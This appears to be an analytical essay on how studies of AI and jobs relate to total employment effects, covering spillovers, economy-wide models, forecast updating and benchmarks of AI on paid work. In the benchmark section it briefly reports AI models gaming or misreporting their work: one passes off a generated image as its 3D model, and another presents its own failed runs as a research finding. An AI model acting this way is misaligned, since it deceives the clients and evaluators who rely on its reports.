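Here $Y$ is output, $L$ is hours worked, $K$ is capital and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. If labour productivity grows by 2.5%, capital per hour grows by 4% and $\alpha$ is 0.35, then 1.4 percentage points of the productivity growth come from additional capital and 1.1 from greater efficiency. Fortune (2026) reports that total factor productivity has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds no sign of a technology boom after adjusting for hours or for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

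Some firms can gain a lot from AI even when the national effect is small. Furman divides firms into those that have lost productivity while learning to use AI, a majority that have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% that already benefit substantially. If that 10% gained 10%, another 30% lost 2% and the rest did not change, average productivity would rise by only 0.4%.

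## Why relative gaps are not total effects

Adding up firms' gains and losses in this way assumes that no firm gains at another's expense. Most studies of AI and jobs depend on a similar assumption, because they compare two groups, such as exposed and unexposed occupations or chatbot users and non-users. If AI also affects the comparison group, the difference between them can be much larger or much smaller than AI's total effect.

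### Two opposite cases

Suppose a freelance platform has 100 writers and 100 video editors, who each earn $100 a day. AI cuts demand for writing by 20%, and 10 writers move to video editing. The remaining 90 writers now share $8,000 a day, or about $89 each, and the 110 video editors share $10,000, or about $91 each. A difference-in-differences estimate would show only that writers lost about $2 more than video editors. The average worker has lost $10, because 200 people now share $18,000 instead of $20,000. That average loss would be the same however many writers moved, but the gap between the two groups would have been $20 if nobody had moved and almost zero if 11 writers had.

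Counting workers instead of earnings gives the opposite error. All 200 people still have work, but there are now 18% fewer writers than video editors, which looks like a large loss of jobs.

In the second case, clients shift their budgets. Writing and video editing each start with 100 job posts. Writing posts fall to 80 because clients use AI. Some of those clients spend the savings on videos, so video editing posts rise to 110. The gap is 30 percentage points, although writing lost only 20% of its posts and the platform lost 5% overall.

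| | Earnings, when workers move | Posts, when budgets move |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | −11.1% | −20% |
| Video editing | −9.1% | +10% |
| Difference-in-differences | −2 points | −30 points |
| Whole platform | −10% | −5% |

In the lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, the economist Benjamin Moll gives a general formula for this problem. Leaving out time subscripts, it is

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma X + e_i$$

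Here $y_i$ is the outcome for group $i$, $x_i$ is its exposure and $X$ is average exposure across all groups. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of a group's own exposure, and $\gamma$ is the effect of average exposure on each group. The total effect is $(\beta+\gamma)X$, but comparing groups identifies only $\beta$, because $X is the same for every group. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. In the first case, $\gamma$ is about −18. In the second, half the market is exposed, $\beta$ is −30 and $\gamma$ is +20, so the total effect is −5.

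The part that a relative gap leaves out can be large enough to reverse a conclusion, as research on Chinese imports shows. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US regions and, as a benchmark, scaled up the regional gap to a national loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs from 1990 to 2007. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two later models built to include the missing part. The one that included links between regions gave a loss of 2.2 million jobs, while the one that let the total supply of labour respond gave a gain of about 1.5 million.

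### Firms that grow at their rivals' expense

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, distinguish the gap between treated and untreated firms, the effect on the treated firms, and the effect of treating the whole market. Suppose 100 web developers sell similar websites, and AI lets each user build 20% more of them. Assume that customers buy only 0.5% more when the price falls by 1%:

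| | 10 developers use AI | All 100 use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a website | −4% | −31% |
| Revenue of a developer with AI | +15% | −17% |
| Revenue of a developer without AI | −4% | none left |

With 10 users, the revenue gap is 19 points in favour of AI, yet developers as a group lose revenue if everyone adopts it. Studying a smaller group of early users makes the spillover onto each non-user negligible, but the estimate is then even less informative about what happens when everyone has the technology.

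Employment at firms that adopt AI can be just as misleading. Suppose an industry has fixed total sales and 1,000 employees, 200 of them at firms that adopt AI. AI cuts the labour these firms need per sale by 5%, and they use this advantage to take sales from their rivals, raising their own by 12.5%. The adopters' headcount rises from 200 to about 214, and the rivals' falls from 800 to 775. The industry has lost about 11 jobs, even though the adopters' headcount growth is 10 percentage points higher than their rivals', about the gap that Kharazian and colleagues found for heavy users of AI.

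They write that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss", but the results don't support that, because the study doesn't examine whether adopters took sales from rivals. Those rivals may not be in the comparison group, which consists of later adopters on Ramp. If the lost sales came from firms outside the sample, the 10% would be a correct estimate for the adopters, but the study would miss the job losses. Compared with firms that never adopted AI, heavy users' headcount grew by 12.6%. We would expect a larger gap if adopters were taking sales from those firms, but the two groups were already growing at different rates before adoption.

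Minton and Mulligan suggest measuring such spillovers by comparing untreated firms close to the treated ones with untreated firms further away. Ramp could compare non-adopters in narrow industries where most rivals have adopted AI with non-adopters in similar industries where few have. If the first group shrinks more, adopters are probably growing partly by taking business from non-adopters.

Surveys of executives avoid part of this problem because they ask about each firm's own headcount, so gains and losses at different firms can cancel out in the total. Baslandze and colleagues found that, on balance, companies expect AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies expect deeper cuts to routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expect to add more technical jobs. However, these are expectations, and the surveys don't cover self-employed people.

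### Work and workers that leave the records

Spillovers change the comparison group, but work can also disappear from a record altogether while a person still does it. The direction of the error depends on the kind of exit:

| Record | What leaves it | Estimated loss of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Platform payments and job posts | Work that clients give to their own staff | Too large |
| Platform payments and job posts | Clients and freelancers who deal directly | Too large |
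| Platform payments and job posts | Work that clients move to an agency abroad | Too large |
| Freelancers' profiles | People who close their accounts | Too small |
| Payroll files | Employees who become contractors | Too large |
| Payroll files | Jobs that employers move abroad | Too large worldwide, but correct for the home country |
| Balanced panels of firms | Hiring by new firms | Too large |
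| Balanced panels of firms | Firms that close because of AI | Too small |
| All of them | Firms that nobody founds because AI-equipped rivals are too strong | Too small |

The first exit could make one event look like evidence for two effects. Suppose a firm with 27 employees stops paying a designer through Upwork, hires her and buys AI tools. The designer has only changed contracts, but in Stevens's data the firm's freelance spending falls and its AI spending rises, which looks like substitution. In the later headcount study, the same firm adopts AI and its headcount grows by 3.7%, more than a third of the average gain for heavy users. Some firms may well appear in both studies, since both use Ramp's customers.

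Payroll files keep a worker who changes occupation, but a move from a more exposed occupation to a less exposed one widens the gap between them twice, because it shrinks the first group and enlarges the second. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that displaced workers who make such moves can enlarge the measured decline. The effect could be big in the ADP data. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, about 51 had exposed jobs and 47 had less exposed ones. If both groups had shrunk by the same 2% as the total, the numbers would have been 56 and 42. So if about five people in every 100 took a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, that would account for the whole 19% gap without any effect on young people's total employment.

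At the other extreme, nobody moved, and without AI exposed jobs would have grown by 10% like the others, to 63. In that case, 12 jobs per 100 young workers are missing. The same gap is therefore consistent with anything from no missing jobs to 12, or more if AI also slowed growth in the less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, so large moves by people who already have jobs are unlikely. But a graduate who takes a first job in nursing instead of accounting has not switched, so the test misses the moves that matter most when hiring falls. They also write that moves to less exposed jobs don't fully offset the decline. The totals support this, but they don't show that AI caused the shortfall.

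### Models of the whole economy

Economists can estimate a total effect from a relative gap by building a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and workers' choices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The model calculates the part of the total that the gap leaves out, using assumptions about how workers and customers respond.

In *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, Koca (2025) assumes that AI does some tasks in each occupation at no cost and that workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks. If AI takes over a share $m$ of the tasks, each worker's output rises by a factor of $1/(1-m)$. With 40% of tasks automated, a translator produces 67% more, but the price of translation falls.

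The effect on pay depends on demand. If nobody changes occupation and other prices stay the same, translators' wages rise by 29% when the elasticity of demand is 2 and fall by 40% when it is 0.5. Translators can then move to other occupations, where they compete with the workers already there. Koca estimated these moves from the work histories of 2% of people in Germany between 1998 and 2021, and found that all-rounders do better than specialists because they lose less by switching.

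The model in Althoff and Reichardt (2026), *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also lets workers learn new skills on the job. AI can automate a task, make people faster at it, or make it easier, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio between high and low wages falls by 24%.

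Adding the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, cuts the rise in average wages to 0.3%, while the wage ratio still falls by 15%. The total effect is therefore much more sensitive to this assumption than the relative effect. Results on who gains can also differ between models. Koca cites a Danish model in which lower-income workers end up worse off, and suggests that the difference from his own results comes largely from the two models' assumptions about the AI shock and about how easily one kind of output can replace another.

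Both models largely assume their results for total employment. Every worker chooses an occupation in each period, so weaker demand leads to moves and lower wages but not to unemployment. Both models also assume competitive markets and use language models' ratings of AI's abilities, which contain errors. They also assume that people will respond to AI as they responded to earlier changes, although AI may affect many of the jobs they would have moved to.

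Data since ChatGPT's release can test only part of such a model. In an earlier version of their paper, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) found that occupations they expected to benefit had gained a larger share of total wages, with about 8% of the predicted long-run change visible by mid-2025. But a change in shares doesn't test the prediction that average wages will rise.

The Richmond Fed working paper *Estimating the Missing Intercept* proposes a statistical method that estimates group and total effects together. The method still requires a credible way to separate cause from coincidence, which is hard to find for AI because ChatGPT was released across the US all at once, while interest rates were rising rapidly.

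### How the main findings fit together

The main findings can all be true at once, even if AI has no effect on total employment. This invented economy has 1,000 workers:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 10 | 7 | −30% |
| Staff at firms that use AI heavily | 40 | 44 | +10% |
| Young staff elsewhere, in exposed jobs | 40 | 36 | −10% |
| Young staff elsewhere, in other jobs | 30 | 33 | +10% |
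| Older staff elsewhere, at firms that encourage chatbots | 380 | 380 | 0% |
| Older staff elsewhere, at firms that don't | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Suppose three freelancers and one young worker from an exposed job join firms that use AI heavily, and three other young workers take less exposed jobs. A researcher would find a fall in freelance work, growth at heavy users of AI, an 18% gap among young workers and no effect from encouraging chatbot use, even though nobody has lost work. If AI then reduced employment in every group by 3%, total employment would also fall by 3%, but the relative gaps between the groups would stay the same. National statistics would show the fall but not that AI caused it.

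The absence of any effect on chatbot users' pay in Denmark is consistent with AI having changed pay for users and non-users alike, or for neither. Employers compete for both groups of accountants, so AI could raise or lower all accountants' pay without opening a gap between users and non-users. Similarly, the similar trends in base pay across exposure groups in the ADP data don't rule out a change common to all of them.

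Meng and Chen calculated how large a job loss could be consistent with null results from comparisons between US occupations. In surveys, employed adults spent 4.1–6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4–2.2% of their hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of hours spent with AI. The two comparisons they re-estimated don't rule this out, since they allow falls of up to 0.39% and 0.45%. With roughly 160 million people employed in the US, cuts on this scale would eliminate more than 2 million jobs. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to measured exposure and that spillovers don't depend on exposure. Any loss common to all occupations would be additional.

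Two findings conflict only if they describe the same gap for similar workers or firms over the same period. Growth at AI adopters doesn't contradict the young workers' gap, since one compares firms and the other compares occupations. It also doesn't contradict the Danish finding that total hours barely changed at workplaces that encourage chatbots, because most of Ramp's adopters spend little on AI and their headcount barely changed either.

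The clearest conflict is between the ADP records and the American Community Survey. For the same age group, exposure scores and years, the gap is six times as large in the ADP records as in the survey, so they can't both be accurate for the country as a whole. The ADP records and Lambert and Schindler's hiring records also give different estimates of the share of the fall in junior hiring that remote work explains.

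Heavy AI users on Ramp gained staff, including juniors, but some other studies of AI adopters found losses. Differences between the samples can't easily explain this conflict. If all of these estimates are right, AI's effect on a firm's hiring must vary greatly with the kind of firm or how it uses AI, so no single estimate can represent adopters in general.

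## Using these studies in forecasts

A forecast of AI's effect on work needs the total change in employment, its timing, and a way to predict how much firms will use AI as it improves. Studies that compare groups don't supply these directly, but they can still shift a forecast, as long as the forecaster asks how likely each finding would have been if large job losses were not coming.

Few researchers have estimated a total. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, attribute to language models a rise of about 0.2 percentage points in the natural rate of US unemployment by mid-2026. The natural rate is the unemployment that remains when the economy is in neither a boom nor a slump. If a share $s$ of workers lose their jobs each month and a share $f$ of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at

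$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

With $s$ at 1.5% and $f$ at 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. If the job-finding rate $f$ falls slightly, to 28.8%, unemployment rises to 5.0%. In a labour force of about 170 million, that 0.2-point rise is roughly 340,000 more unemployed people.

Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board estimated trends in job-finding and job-loss rates for workers with different levels of AI exposure and adoption. Job finding had weakened most in the groups with high exposure and adoption, while job loss had changed about equally across groups. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain. Their method accounts for each group's earlier trend and the business cycle, but a lasting change such as remote work could still affect the results.

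Results also depend on how workers are grouped. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), sorts workers by a different exposure score and does not account for AI adoption. By that score, unemployment since 2022 has risen slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 percentage points).

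### Updating on an ambiguous finding

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to large displacement, meaning that AI lowers total US employment by at least 5% by the end of 2030. New payroll data then show a wider gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in other jobs. The forecaster judges that a wider gap was 80% likely if large displacement is coming and 50% likely if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

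$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.41$$

so the forecast should rise from 30% to 41%. The size of the update depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.8/0.5 or 1.6. If the gap had not widened, the same judgements would have lowered the forecast to 15%. Anyone unwilling to go down to 15% in that case shouldn't go up to 41% in this one.

Rival explanations push the ratio towards one. Let $r$ be the probability that interest rates, remote work or something else would have widened the gap without AI. If large displacement is coming, let there also be a 60% chance that AI widens the gap by itself. The ratio is then

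$$\frac{r + 0.6(1-r)}{r}$$

| Chance that rival causes widen the gap | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after seeing a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 41% |
| 80% | 1.15 | 33% |

Controlling for remote work or interest rates lowers $r$, so it helps a forecaster even if it leaves the estimated gap unchanged.

Even with proof that AI caused the gap, a forecaster would still have to allow in the 50% for the possibility that AI permanently reduces demand for junior accountants while total employment stays the same.

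Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. The workforce data company Revelio Labs runs a monthly tracker that repeats the ADP design with online profiles. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that the tracker put the gap for the youngest workers at 20% in August 2026. If this were independent evidence with the same ratio of 1.6, the forecast would rise again, from 41% to 52%. But the tracker covers the same labour market, so any cause of the ADP gap other than AI would also affect the tracker's figure. The tracker's result makes it less likely that the ADP gap is a measurement error, but does little to show why the gap exists.

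### What a null result implies for later years

Many studies find no effect on total employment. Esposito and Zhang argue that this isn't strong evidence against large effects later, because payroll totals can look the same whether AI is spreading slowly or having no effect.

In their model, a business uses AI for a task once the full cost, including human review and correction, is lower than the cost of a person doing it. The business then needs fewer hours of paid work immediately, but takes years to win the additional customers that lower costs make possible. AI also makes new products cheaper to develop, and new firms hire only after they have something to sell. Job losses therefore come before job creation. The researchers simulated a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency and a 25% cut in the effort needed to start a project:

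| Time over which the efficiency gain spreads | Largest fall in hours of paid work |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5–4.6% |
| 2 years, if existing businesses expand slowly | 1.1–1.9% |
| 5 years or more | at most 1% |
| 7 years | at most 0.6% |

In the main seven-year case, hours are down by only 0.23% after about four years and have recovered by the end. That dip is too small to detect in payroll totals.

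They then looked for an effect in job gains and losses across 72 US industries from late 2022 to early 2026. For each one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, establishments that existed before ChatGPT lost 1.1 percentage points more of their industry's 2019 employment, with a standard error of 1.9. The 95% interval runs from 2.6 points less to 4.8 points more, so the result is consistent with either a sizeable extra loss or no extra loss.

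The argument depends on the seven-year pace. Esposito and Zhang chose it because 45% of employed US adults used generative AI for their job by the second quarter of 2026, about seven years after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. Few people had any use for GPT-2 at work, though. Reaching 45% took three and a half years from the release of ChatGPT, and faster diffusion would have made a large effect easier to see by now. But a worker who opens a chatbot once a week counts as a user, so firms' efficiency may be rising much more slowly than the number of users.

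Forecasters can calculate how much a null result should change a forecast in the same way as they would for a gap. Suppose a payroll effect would appear by early 2026 with a probability of 10% if large displacement is coming by 2030, and 2% otherwise. Seeing no effect then lowers a 30% forecast of large displacement only to 28%. If the first probability were 60%, the same null result would lower the forecast to 15%. Most of the disagreement about null results is about how likely an effect would be to appear this early if large displacement were coming.

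None of this makes large losses likely. In the researchers' simulation, hours of paid work are 0.3% above their starting path after 15 years. The researchers warn that payroll statistics can also overstate losses, because they record new work late. With an average delay of one to three years, the 0.23% fall would be measured as 0.6–1.0%. In 2024, the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most such businesses are part-time, and the count alone doesn't link their growth to AI. Both researchers work at micro1, which recruits experts to help train AI models, so they have an interest in the idea that AI creates new kinds of work.

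### Scaling up the best-known numbers

The opposite mistake is to apply a striking result from a small group to all workers. The 19% shortfall in the ADP data is among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, and amounts to about 0.9% of the sample's employment. Even if ADP's firms were typical of the country, that would be around 1.4 million jobs, compared with about 30 million if 19% of all US jobs disappeared.

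Stevens's ratio of three cents of AI spending to each dollar of labour replaced comes from firms that had relied heavily on freelancers. Applying it to US firms more broadly gives an even less plausible result. US executives expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, which at that ratio would replace about $69,000 of work per employee, or most of a typical salary. Yet the same executives expected to cut headcount by about 1% over three years.

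### How old the evidence is

By December 2026, even the most recent payroll results are several months old:

| Evidence | Data end | Age at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danish records of pay and hours | December 2024 | 23 months |
| Stevens's freelance payments | September 2025 | 14 months |
| Headcounts of Ramp's customers | February 2026 | 9 months |
| US job gains and losses by industry | March 2026 | 8 months |
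| ADP payroll records | June 2026 | 5 months |

The true lag is longer for headcounts, because they reflect years of past hiring. In the earlier example, 55% of young workers leave their employer or their age group each year. At that rate, 45% of those employed in June 2026 were already there in June 2025. If every firm had halved its hiring of young people in June 2026, that month's headcount would barely have changed.

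Firms also take time to change how they work. A company that hired fewer analysts in spring 2026 probably set its budget in late 2025, based on what its staff had managed to do with that year's models. The ADP gap is therefore evidence about how employers responded to older and weaker AI. It can't show how they will respond to the models released in late 2026, so a forecast also needs tests of those models. The tests can't replace the payroll data, because they don't show how quickly employers will use the models.

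### Tests of AI on paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that people had already completed for pay. The 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and included architectural drawings, animations and web applications, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and count a project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

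The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The top score rose from 6 projects to 38. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would be roughly 12% to 21%.

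Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions rather than better models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also had a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one. These changes are reasonable if the aim is to measure what a business could achieve today.

The costs are also far above three cents on the dollar. A client who spent the $150 limit on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, while a professional costs $633 on average. Most projects stayed below the limit, and a client who knew which ones suited AI would pay much less, but three cents on the dollar would be $19 for the average project.

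The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out projects that require talking to the client. When the index launched, AI did best on audio, logos, report writing and looking up data. AI could therefore have a low overall score even if writing jobs on freelance platforms fell steeply.

Acceptance rates also depend on who grades the work. An automated judge, tuned to match human verdicts on older models, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share human judges accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own malformed 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to notice.

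Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. That still counts as failing, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in the November round, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

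Scores like these can rise steadily for a long time before firms hand over any work. Suppose a task has ten requirements, a firm delegates it only if AI usually meets them all, and success on each is independent. If AI meets each requirement 65% of the time, it meets all ten 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and a flawed draft can still save time, but the calculation helps explain how AI could have little effect on employment for years and then a large one.

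Epoch has already automated part of one task, producing basic charts, and removed it from the test. This creates a composition effect, because dropping the tasks that AI can do leaves only harder ones. A forecaster who follows only the average score would miss this, the clearest case of substitution.

AI already does better than people on some well-defined tasks. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants attempt simplified tasks from an accounting benchmark built by Mercor, where Barton works. The accountants scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts at four of the tasks, taking under ten minutes each time. Accountants are among the most exposed workers in the ADP study, so this result makes substitution in accounting more plausible.

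Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects remained muted.

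### Forecasts of job loss

Public forecasts are based mostly on AI's abilities and on history rather than on labour microdata. SIEPR cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%. From 5%, that would be an increase of 15 percentage points, 75 times the increase Ahn and Carollo estimate so far. People who expect rapid change point to how fast AI is spreading and how many kinds of office work it can do. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" reply that earlier technologies took decades to transform businesses and created new jobs as they eliminated old ones.

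Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he gave it. In February 2026, he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. His test is direct evidence about one person's work, but it doesn't show what Epoch would do with any time saved. Esposito and Zhang use labour records to rule out a sudden shock of the size they simulated, but the recovery they predict comes from their model's assumptions.

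Workers expect a lot of job loss. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which US workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. If they were right, around 32 million people would lose their jobs. In a separate 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing a job for any reason at 13% over one year, which compounds to about 24% over two.

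Individual estimates vary widely around the average. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%. Users gave an average of 25%, and each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even among people in similar occupations. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn what AI can do by using it. This makes their beliefs a useful signal about AI's abilities, but using a chatbot teaches them little about their employer's plans or the demand for its product.

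Hartley and colleagues conclude that these fears "are not borne out", because they found no significant effect on job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. That conclusion is early, since they first asked all workers the question in March 2026 and it covers the two years to March 2028. They had asked AI users since 2025, and for those users the lack of layoffs is already some evidence against the higher figure. But if firms mainly cut hiring, as the payroll records suggest, few people who already have jobs will lose them, so workers' fears could prove wrong even if AI substantially reduces demand for labour.

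### Choosing the evidence in advance

A forecaster should write down which measure to follow before the next data arrive, including the age group, the exposure groups, the starting month and the rule for missing job titles. "The ADP gap" is too vague, because the researchers' original measure fell to about 5% in the same year that their new one reached 19%. When researchers revise a number, the forecaster should redo the original update with the new figure, because treating the revision as fresh evidence counts the same months twice.

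Results also need weights for how much work they cover. The effect on total employment is

$$\Delta = \sum_g w_g \delta_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of employment and $\delta_g$ is the total effect on that group. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations held about 4.2% of the jobs in the ADP sample in 2022. If all of those jobs vanished and nothing replaced them, employment would fall by 4.2%, which is still below the 5% in the example forecast. Large displacement would have to reach older workers or less exposed occupations, so changes there are more informative than a further fall among the young.

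The table applies this to data that might arrive by the end of 2027. The likelihoods are illustrative, and each row starts again from a 30% forecast:

| Observation | Likelihood if large displacement is coming | Likelihood if not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ADP gap reaches 25% on the August 2026 definition | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| The American Community Survey shows a gap above 10 points | 50% | 15% | 59% |
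| Layoffs of 35- to 49-year-olds rise in exposed jobs relative to other jobs | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| The ADP gap shrinks below 10% | 10% | 35% | 11% |

A wider ADP gap would change the forecast least, because causes other than AI may already be widening it and could continue to do so. A large gap in the national survey would remove the doubt about whether ADP's firms are typical. Layoffs of experienced workers would change the forecast most, since remote work and a hiring freeze mainly hurt people starting out. The four rows are related, so a forecaster who saw two of these changes at once could not simply multiply their ratios.
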